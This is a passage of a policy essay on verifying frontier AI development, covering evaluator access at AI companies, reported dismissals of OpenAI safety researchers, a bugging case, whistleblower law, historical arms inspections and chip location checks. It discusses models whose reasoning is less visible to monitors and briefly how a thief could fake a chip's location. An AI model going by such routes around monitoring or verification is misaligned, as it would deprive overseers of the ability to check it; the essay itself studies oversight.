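These measures deal mainly with carelessness and break-ins. They also limit how much any one disloyal employee could take, but a researcher who has legitimately studied a training method still knows it when she changes jobs. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar people from working for a competitor, so a developer there would have to rely on nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law.

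Secrecy inside an evaluator has drawbacks too. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no laboratory is close to some capability. A researcher who saw something alarming would have to wait for METR's official report. Separating project teams also makes it harder for METR to compare developers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

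A developer may trust the evaluators and still fear what its own employees tell them. This fear became public in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on chains of thought before they joined the company, and Wang was a co-author.

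The Hindustan Times gives the fullest account of the events before the dismissals. During the summer, people at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

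Korbak was meanwhile helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak communicated with him over OpenAI's Slack and the messaging app Signal. Staff at OpenAI disagreed about the investigation's scope. The company says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access.

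On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he expressed concern about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages in their Signal chats with the suspected leaker to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect. Greenblatt denies giving the site confidential information. About a week later, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

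OpenAI first said that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to Mowshowitz, and that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the company's oversight bodies. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day, in a note reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decision concerned safety advocacy, said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and promised to keep forgiving good-faith mistakes. They gave no details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was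 not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI attributed his dismissal to how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he understood as an accusation of leaking. According to the Associated Press (2026), he believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

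Wang, by contrast, said on X that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email inbox, Financial Express reports. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, then opened a sensitive email by mistake and immediately told the executive. The OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI considered a breach.

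Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is right. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, so the dispute in his case is about the limits of that work and whether he could have known them. The researchers wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, whereas OpenAI calls the policies clear. A dated copy of the rules that applied in August would help settle this. The contents of the Signal messages will be harder to establish. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But the deletion may also have destroyed evidence that could have cleared the researchers or supported the company.

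Mowshowitz writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. He mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. In that case OpenAI specified the offence. Mowshowitz thinks this made the company look worse and may explain why it said less this time. He also accepts that OpenAI could have legal and ethical reasons for its silence.

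The dismissals can weaken outside checks whichever account is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the effect he describes could be large even if evaluators' access agreements stay the same. Suppose 20 of a developer's 500 researchers know about a problem, and an evaluator interviews 25 researchers chosen at random. She has about a 65% chance of interviewing someone who knows. If only half of those who know would tell her, her chance of hearing about the problem is about 40%. If only one in ten would, it is about 10%.

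### Lists of approved staff

On 16 November, about six weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI announced the agreement under which Apollo may speak freely only with employees the company has approved. The public evidence doesn't show that the dismissals led to this rule, despite the timing. OpenAI was already finalising contracts with assessors when it defended the dismissals on 9 October, and it had been concerned about what evaluators might learn since at least the summer.

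The list partly meets a request from the three researchers, whose letter urged OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". An employee on the list can be reasonably sure that talking to Apollo is part of her job, but the list doesn't give that assurance to colleagues who aren't on it.

Approved lists are most harmful when evaluators are checking claims about how people behaved. Evaluators can test a model themselves, and logs may show that someone turned off a monitor. But the logs probably won't show that a manager asked for it to meet a deadline, or that an engineer objected. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale says employees "help you find your blind spots". In the example above, a company that picked the 25 interviewees could leave out all 20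 people who knew about the problem. It might do so unintentionally, by choosing the staff who work most closely on the agreed topics.

Anthropic's rules for METR restrict which topics employees may discuss instead of which employees METR may interview. This relies more on employees' judgement, since any of them might mention an excluded design by accident, but it allows evaluators to hear from someone the company didn't expect. OpenAI could move in that direction without giving up all control. It could let evaluators draw names at random from a staff directory. OpenAI could still object to individuals for stated reasons, and the evaluators could publish the number of objections. Staff could get a written list of forbidden topics before each interview.

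### The recording device in a conference room

On 30 September OpenAI employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, according to the Justice Department, as reported in CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept oral communications with a device, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

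The evidence in the criminal complaint is circumstantial. The room had no camera when someone planted the recorder. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that other cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, though he was not authorized to use it. Prosecutors allege that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build and hide a continuous recorder. A camera that OpenAI added later filmed him entering the room and looking behind the television. Security staff then opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet and a second, similar recorder.

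Prosecutors have not accused any foreign government. In October they emphasised the engineer's Saudi connections, telling the court that a member of the royal family had been recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that the judge denied bail and questioned the Saudi consulate's offer to cover his full bond. Prosecutors later acknowledged that they knew of no evidence of spying, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that the same judge then released him on a $1 million bond.

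At the release hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, on one of Alfozan's devices, and trade-secret material on his computer. The recordings, if authentic, matter more, because an engineer may have confidential files on a computer for ordinary reasons. Alfozan's lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

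In an earlier case, prosecutors did allege theft for the benefit of others. The U.S. Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies in China (*Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*). A jury convicted him in January 2026.

Ding and Alfozan were both employees, so tighter rules for evaluators would not have prevented what prosecutors alleged. A company that finds a recorder behind a television may still restrict everyone's access. According to the complaint, Alfozan used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives met outside partners. An embedded evaluator might use the same kind of tool to see who attended a meeting about an accident. If the developer removed the tool from her laptop or confined her to one room, she would depend on the company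 for an account of that meeting. She would also have fewer chances to see whether staff followed security rules on an ordinary day.

Logging searches would be less disruptive than blocking them, because evaluators could keep the tool. The developer could still detect someone who repeatedly looked up rooms he had no reason to enter. Evaluators' searches would reveal what they suspected, however, so the logs should go to a security officer who doesn't report to the team under review.

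### What leaks reveal

The public learns from some leaks about matters that official checks leave out. One example is Astra's reported new technique, which concerned how much of a model's reasoning people can see. Anthropic's architecture exclusion makes the same question difficult for METR. After the article appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist discussed the danger publicly, and in October the company's research leaders agreed that keeping models open to monitoring "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". The dismissed researchers had been pressing for such a commitment since the summer, so the article was not solely responsible. The public also learned only from unnamed sources that the companies were still seeking editorial control over evaluators.

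A leak is weak evidence by itself. Readers can't question an anonymous source, who may have misunderstood the design or have a grudge against the company. The developer may be unable to correct a mistaken leak without revealing the real design. Pachocki called the story confused but did not explain what Astra does, so readers could not check whether he was right.

An evaluator with access could find out whether a leaked story was true. Leaks are particularly useful where evaluators must request each document, because they may learn from a news report that there is something to request. But developers often respond to leaks by giving fewer people access, and innocent employees may suffer in the search for the source. Employees can avoid some of this damage by reporting problems confidentially to a regulator, provided the law protects them.

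### Whistleblower protection in California and the EU

California and the European Union both protect some AI whistleblowers. California does so through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and the EU through its 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extended to cover breaches of the AI Act itself.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| In force for AI developers | Since January 2026 | Since August 2026 |
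| People protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees and people who work for a contractor or supplier |
| Subjects covered | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Who may receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority; the public in limited circumstances |

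An employee in California who sues must first show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Balesni's internal warnings about unreadable reasoning might qualify if he reasonably believed they revealed a specific danger of that size, but a court could decide that the danger was too general. Korbak's conversations with METR would not qualify, because SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among those who may receive a report. It doesn't list journalists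 either. SB 53 also wouldn't protect an evaluator who went to the attorney general, because she doesn't work for the developer.

The European rules cover more people and would be more likely to protect an evaluator. They also protect whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets, if the disclosure meets the directive's other conditions. A whistleblower may go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, or if the public faces an imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025.

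But conduct can be dangerous without breaching the AI Act, and it is unclear how far the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. The directive would also do little for an engineer in San Francisco with an American contract. She could report to the AI Office in confidence, but if her employer found out and dismissed her, a European court might have no power to reinstate her.

Neither law clearly protects an employee who tells an evaluator about a problem when no one has yet broken a rule and no catastrophe is in sight. Developers could provide that protection by contract, promising not to penalise employees for good-faith conversations with evaluators on permitted subjects and to give written reasons if they dismiss anyone whose job includes such conversations.

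## When covert operations are exposed

When a state's covert operation becomes public, other states may stop accepting a whole method of verification, whereas a company that discovers a leak may cut off only a few people's access. Which method the states reject depends on whether the operation involved inspectors working for an intelligence agency, a hidden weapons programme, or equipment that a supplier had secretly rigged.

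### American eavesdropping inside UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. UNSCOM's video cameras eventually covered more than 300 sites.

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In January 1999 The Washington Post reported that UNSCOM had helped American agencies listen to the communications of Saddam Hussein's security services (Gellman, 1999). UNSCOM's leaders knew of this operation, which used commercial scanners to pick up radio messages between Iraqis who were hiding weapons. The units that hid the weapons also protected Saddam, so the recordings were useful for more than disarmament. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials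 admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the inspections. In 1996 UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekeus, complained to the CIA's director that UNSCOM had carried out three collection missions and received none of the data.

In March, Gellman (1999) described another operation, which the United States had kept from UNSCOM's chairmen. Inspectors originally drove out to collect tapes from the cameras, but in 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad through radio relays. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in them to intercept microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages were generally unrelated to forbidden weapons.

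The March account relies on unnamed officials and classified documents, and the US government would not confirm it. Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi counterintelligence officers were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. If the account is accurate, being able to open the equipment did not protect Iraq. American officials had considered the risk that the operation would discredit arms inspections, but they thought discovery was unlikely. Yet UNSCOM technicians noticed strange bursts of radio traffic when American spy planes flew over, and an Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed what was happening.

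The inspections had already ended when these reports appeared. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before American and British air strikes in December, about three weeks before the January reports. But the reports made it harder to send UNSCOM back. Inter Press Service wrote that the United States and Britain could no longer press for a return to the old arrangements. The reports also claimed that the eavesdropping had helped Washington choose targets for the December strikes, which gave Iraq a reason to see the inspections and the bombing as one campaign.

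### New rules for UNSCOM's successor

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Britain's Iraq Inquiry, in *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, attributes the decision to allegations that UNSCOM had been biased and that Western agencies had used it to spy. The organisational plan in United Nations (2000) changed several of the old practices:

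| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Governments lent and paid most of them | The UN paid them, and they could not take instructions from any government |
| Free experts from governments | Normal practice | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's approval |
| Intelligence | Governments supplied it, and the United States also collected its own | Governments could supply it but received none in return |
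| Access within Iraq | Immediate and unrestricted | The same |

The Security Council therefore changed whom the inspectors worked for and where their information went, but left their access to sites unchanged. *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000) reports that Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's first chairman, insisted on keeping inspections without notice. The new rules made it harder to use government specialists, who often know the most about weapons. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, so UNMOVIC also risked losing their experience, although former staff could apply for the new jobs.

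Iraq still refused to admit inspectors. The Iraq Inquiry attributes this mainly to the terms on offer, which did not guarantee an end to sanctions. UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. The new staffing rules answered one of Iraq's objections but gave it no reason to want inspectors.

An international AI inspectorate could adopt the same rules, but doing so would be expensive. It could not match the salaries that frontier developers pay, so it would be tempted to borrow engineers from governments or companies, as UNSCOM did.

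### Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Nobody has publicly proved a comparable operation inside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, but Iran says its enemies exploit the agency's work. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaking its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. In July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency.

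On 9 September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a new framework, and inspectors returned to some facilities. Iran ended the agreement in November after the IAEA's board demanded information about its uranium, according to Colorado Politics' *Iran ends cooperation with UN watchdog IAEA seeking nuclear inspections* (2025). A new American and Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but Iran kept them out of the other bombed sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the board referred Iran to the Security Council that month for the first time in 20 years.

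By mid-November the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" more than a year earlier. Inspectors who return after such a gap have to reconstruct what happened to the material in the meantime. Inspectors under an AI agreement would face the same problem if a state disconnected the devices that recorded its clusters' traffic.

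Two days after the IAEA circulated its report, an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended. He said the agency probably wanted to assess "the effectiveness of American weaponry", according to The Straits Times' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*. This objection applies even if no inspector is a spy, because an honest report that a tunnel had survived the bombing would help anyone planning to bomb it again.

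The war alone could explain why Iran keeps inspectors out. Iran also wants the United States to lift sanctions and release frozen assets, and access is one of the few things it can offer in return. A government hiding uranium would have good reason to accuse inspectors of spying. The case therefore can't show how much the fear of espionage adds to these other motives.

A government can also cast suspicion on inspectors without recruiting any of them. In November the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran replied that the reward could tempt IAEA inspectors to gather intelligence for Washington, and Grossi had to reassure Iran that the inspectors would try to protect confidential information. A state that offered rewards to whistleblowers in a rival's AI laboratories could cause the same problem, unless it made inspectors ineligible and kept the reward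 program separate from inspections.

### Defectors and the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk. The accident raised suspicion in the West, but governments did not organise a joint response. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

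Pasechnik's information was detailed and credible enough for the American president and the British prime minister to confront Mikhail Gorbachev, according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British weapons inspector who took part in the visits that followed. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that the Soviet bioweapons programme included nearly 50 scientific institutes and production facilities with civilian cover, as well as five military facilities.

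American and British officials visited four institutes in January 1991 at Gorbachev's invitation. The long negotiations over terms had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors away from chambers for testing airborne germs. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former institute, officials said milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors could recognise poor explanations because Pasechnik had known all four institutes well.

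In September 1992, after another defector provided information, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to accept visits to any non-military biological site. Teams visited four sites at 24 hours' notice in late 1993 and early 1994. At three, they found evidence of activity since 1975, such as large-scale production in reinforced buildings and space for filling weapons. Two of the four plants shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations. Russia defined a "site" by its legal boundaries, so the teams could enter neighbouring buildings only by giving up visits elsewhere.

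The agreement also gave Russia the right to visit American and British sites. In 1994 its inspectors asked to see two plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to compromise commercial secrets, but Pfizer agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The dispute alarmed the American drug industry for years, and the Russian military still cites it in statements carried by the state news agency TASS. A visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went much better. The British government sent advisers to help the company, which answered the Russians' requests and showed that it had never done forbidden work.

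Pasechnik's defection got inspectors into civilian institutes that they could not otherwise have entered, but Russia never opened its military biological sites, which worried them most. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes, but Russia did not give one in return. In 1994 the three governments were still arguing about commercial confidentiality, time limits and access to military sites.

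The defection helped bring about this limited opening, but the Soviet Union was also collapsing, and Kelly thinks the investigation would have been inconceivable in earlier years. The turmoil also made Western governments less willing to press hard.

A later attempt to add inspections to the convention also failed. Rissanen (2002) recounts in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* that in December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate less than two hours before a conference was due to close. Daley blames the failure on disputes over biodefence and export controls as well as commercial secrets, so Pfizer's experience was at most part of the explanation. In September 2001 The New York Times had revealed secret American biodefence research that tested the convention's limits, but the disclosure did not make the United States more willing to accept inspectors.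 According to Rissanen's diplomatic sources, the United States had not included this research in its annual declarations.

### Natanz

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but it had not declared Natanz, so routine inspections did not cover the plant. Iran argued that it had no duty to report the plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

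After the disclosure, other governments no longer accepted that rule. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003, and Iran agreed to report new facilities as soon as it decided to build them. In December it signed an additional protocol that gave inspectors wider access, and it applied the protocol voluntarily until early 2006. But the United States had invaded Iraq in March 2003, and Iran may have made these concessions because it feared being next. European governments were also offering to negotiate.

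### Crypto AG and the trust in neutral suppliers

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and arranged for it to sell machines whose codes they could break. The Germans left the partnership in the 1990s, and the CIA sold the company's assets in 2018.

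A customer could open one of the machines, but the weakness was often in the mathematics of the cipher, so an engineer who found every component in place could still have missed it. Many customers relied on Switzerland's neutrality instead. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, apparently because they suspected the company's ties to the West.

Suspicion did not always drive customers away. Iran arrested one of Crypto's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months. According to the CIA's own history, which the Post quoted, several countries cancelled or suspended contracts after the affair, but Iran soon resumed buying. The 2020 disclosure came too late to show how customers would have reacted to proof, because the CIA had already left and buyers could choose from many other kinds of encryption. The disclosure led to a Swiss parliamentary investigation, which found that Swiss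 intelligence had known about the operation since 1993.

Crypto's machines protected messages and did not verify agreements, but a verifier who accepts a chip's attestation relies on the manufacturer much as Crypto's customers did. Neutral ownership offers her little protection if she can't find out who really owns the company or check the chip's design.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In July 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. On 31 July China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company and asked it to explain alleged security risks and provide proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips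 to report their location. It also claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. The statement gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

In a statement carried by Fortune (2025), Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues that such features should never exist, comparing them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found flaws in the design that could have let others tamper with it.

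The manufacturer's denial that its chips contain an off-switch is a company attestation, and it would be very hard to check by inspecting a chip. Ansari describes a proposal for embedded off-switches that would each need fewer than 40,000 transistors, less than one two-millionth of those in an H100. Nobody has shown that Nvidia's chips contain one.

The regulator may also have had commercial motives. China wants to develop its own chips, and public doubts about the H20 would encourage Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. Raising those doubts would make sense for China even if the H20 were safe. The dispute therefore shows that a state can cite a possible backdoor to justify rejecting equipment, but it does not show that fear of a backdoor was the main reason.

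### Does exposure change what the parties accept?

These cases suggest that the exposure of a hidden programme increases the demand for inspections, while the exposure of spying through inspections reduces what hosts will allow. The earlier calculation of what a clean report is worth can make this more precise. Suppose a verifier thinks that the chance of a violation is p, and wants it to be no more than 5% after a clean report. If inspections wrongly accuse 5% of compliant parties, she needs a detection rate τ such that

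p(1 − τ) / [p(1 − τ) + 0.95(1 − p)] ≤ 5%

When p is 20%, she needs to detect 80% of violations. If a defector reveals a secret programme and she raises p to 50%, she needs to detect 95%. If the host would accept enough access for 85% detection, the two sides could have agreed before the defection but can't afterwards, unless outside pressure leads the host to allow more access. If the host instead discovers that inspectors have been spying and will now accept only enough access for 60% detection, the two sides can't agree even when p is 20%.

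Both kinds of exposure therefore make agreement harder, at least at first. Exposing a hidden programme can still lead to more inspection, because the state that was caught may be under pressure to make concessions. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, and Iran in 2003 had reason to fear an attack. The US government faced no similar pressure over its biodefence research in 2001. At company level, the Hugging Face attack led to calls for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI and Anthropic had a strong interest in appearing cooperative.

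There are too few cases to establish the pattern. It fits four of them reasonably well: the Soviet programme, Natanz, UNSCOM and the IAEA in Iran. If each had an even chance of fitting by luck, all four would fit one time in 16. People also tend to remember cases that make a good story, and each of these four could also be explained by a war, a threat of war or a collapsing state. Only UNSCOM involved well-documented spying through an inspectorate, and its inspectors had left before the public learned the details.

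It is easier to say which methods each kind of disclosure discredits:

| What people learned | Means discredited | Means still usable |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors or their equipment served an intelligence agency | Staff and devices lent by an interested government | Independently paid staff, one-way intelligence, devices that both sides design and check |
| A state ran a hidden programme | The state's own declarations, and inspections limited to declared sites | Visits at short notice to undeclared sites, defectors and whistleblowers, satellites and other national technical means |
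| A supplier secretly rigged its equipment | The supplier's assurances and certificates | Published designs, jointly built devices, measurements taken outside the suspect equipment |

The right-hand column describes what states could still use, not what they agreed to. UNMOVIC had independent staff, but Iraq still rejected it for three years. Russia refused visits to military sites despite the evidence against it.

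### If a secret AI programme came to light

If an engineer defected with proof that China or the United States was training a powerful model in an undeclared data centre, the other government would probably demand inspections. The Soviet case suggests where talks over those inspections could stall.

Private companies build most frontier AI, so reciprocal visits would soon include their offices. If American inspectors asked to see a Chinese laboratory, China could ask to see OpenAI or Anthropic, as Russia asked to see Pfizer. Anthropic withholds its architecture even from METR and would be much more reluctant to show it to Chinese officials. A government that wanted such visits to succeed would have to settle, before a crisis, what companies must reveal. It could also train them to host inspectors, as Britain helped Evans Medical do.

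The negotiators would also need to define a site carefully. A cloud company may serve hundreds of customers from one building, and one customer may spread its work over several countries. If each visit covered only one legal entity, a developer could move a suspicious project to a subsidiary that rents machines in the next room. Inspectors would need the right to follow a job from one machine to another, whoever owns them.

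Advance notice of an inspection matters more for AI than it did for biological weapons. In 1994 the Russians could not dismantle a reinforced production hall in 24 hours, but a laboratory could delete its logs almost at once. Even if the records are intact, inspectors may see them too late. Daley points out that detecting a model after its developer has finished and copied it provides information but no warning. An inspection at that stage might settle a dispute about what the laboratory trained without reducing the danger.

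Military sites would probably be the hardest to open. An agreement that covered only companies would leave the same gap as the agreement with Russia, and a government could exploit that gap by moving its most sensitive training runs to a military data centre.

### Claims of Chinese spies in American laboratories

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, which he left in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. He argued that the companies do little security vetting and called for mandatory background checks and possibly limits on hiring foreigners. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no evidence for the claim beyond his opinion.

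His figure also tells outsiders less than it seems to. Suppose the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, and each had the same small, independent chance q of working for China. The chance of at least one spy would be

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

The probability that at least one employee is a spy reaches 90% when the probability that any given employee is one, q, is only about 1 in 4,300. Someone could be almost certain that a spy existed and still have no good reason to suspect any particular employee. Whether a spy could take anything valuable depends on the spy's access.

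A 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI security, concluded that neither the laboratories nor their data centres could stop a determined state from stealing models. According to TIME, a former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone about two weaknesses that could allow such a theft. Someone had reported one on OpenAI's internal Slack, but the company had left it unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that it wasn't clear what the claims referred to and that they appeared outdated. The published report left out the technical details, so readers could not check either account. Gladstone sells security advice and may benefit from raising alarm, but the independent analyst Greg Allen also told TIME that Chinese intelligence outmatches the companies' defences.

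Weak defences are not evidence that a spy has succeeded. Linwei Ding's conviction is better evidence that an insider can steal secrets for Chinese companies, but he worked at Google, which is not one of the companies Coxon named.

Broad suspicion can harm innocent people. The US Department of Justice ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had treated researchers with Chinese connections as suspects. Rules that exclude people by nationality would also make joint verification harder. A Chinese member of an inspection team could not enter a laboratory that admitted only Americans, and even inspectors from neutral countries might be kept out. Checking each inspector's background and limiting their access to what they need would address espionage without ruling out an international team.

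### Chips that report their location

The lawmakers the Chinese regulator cited wanted to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would have required exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. Such a system could also help verify a treaty by showing whether declared chips were still at their declared sites.

One method uses the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. If the round trip takes t, and signals travel at speed v, the chip can be no farther away than

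d = v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within about 200 kilometres. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Its new owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the signal arrive sooner. (Some radio links are faster than fibre, so a careful verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which makes the limit half as large again.)

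Slow replies are harder to interpret because a crowded network can make a chip seem farther away than it is. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or in the wrong country. The verifier can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, but she will still need to visit some sites. A thief who extracted the chip's private key could also answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip ran elsewhere.

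The location check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, so it exposes much less than an inspection of the cluster. The buyer mainly worries about what else the manufacturer may have installed. A chip only needs to sign a number to prove where it is, whereas a kill switch has to respond to a command from outside. Someone who can't inspect the design may not be able to tell whether a chip that can prove its location also has a kill switch.

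The manufacturer could reduce this worry by putting the location check in published software that the owner can read and switch off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind. In its essay on backdoors, Nvidia accepts monitoring tools that work with the user's knowledge and consent. An owner who turned off the check would look suspicious, but the manufacturer could not use the check to turn off the chip. Network taps that the owner also controlled could record everything the software sent.

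A rule that one country imposes will be harder for the other to accept than one they agree on together, even if the technology is identical. In the H20 dispute, China's regulator treated a proposal in Washington as grounds for suspecting chips already on sale. If such suspicion leads China to switch to its own chips sooner, an American location requirement will cover a shrinking share of China's computing. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop more ambitious controls, such as meters that count a chip's operations, and another four years to deploy them widely. By then, China may no longer depend on the chips that contain them.
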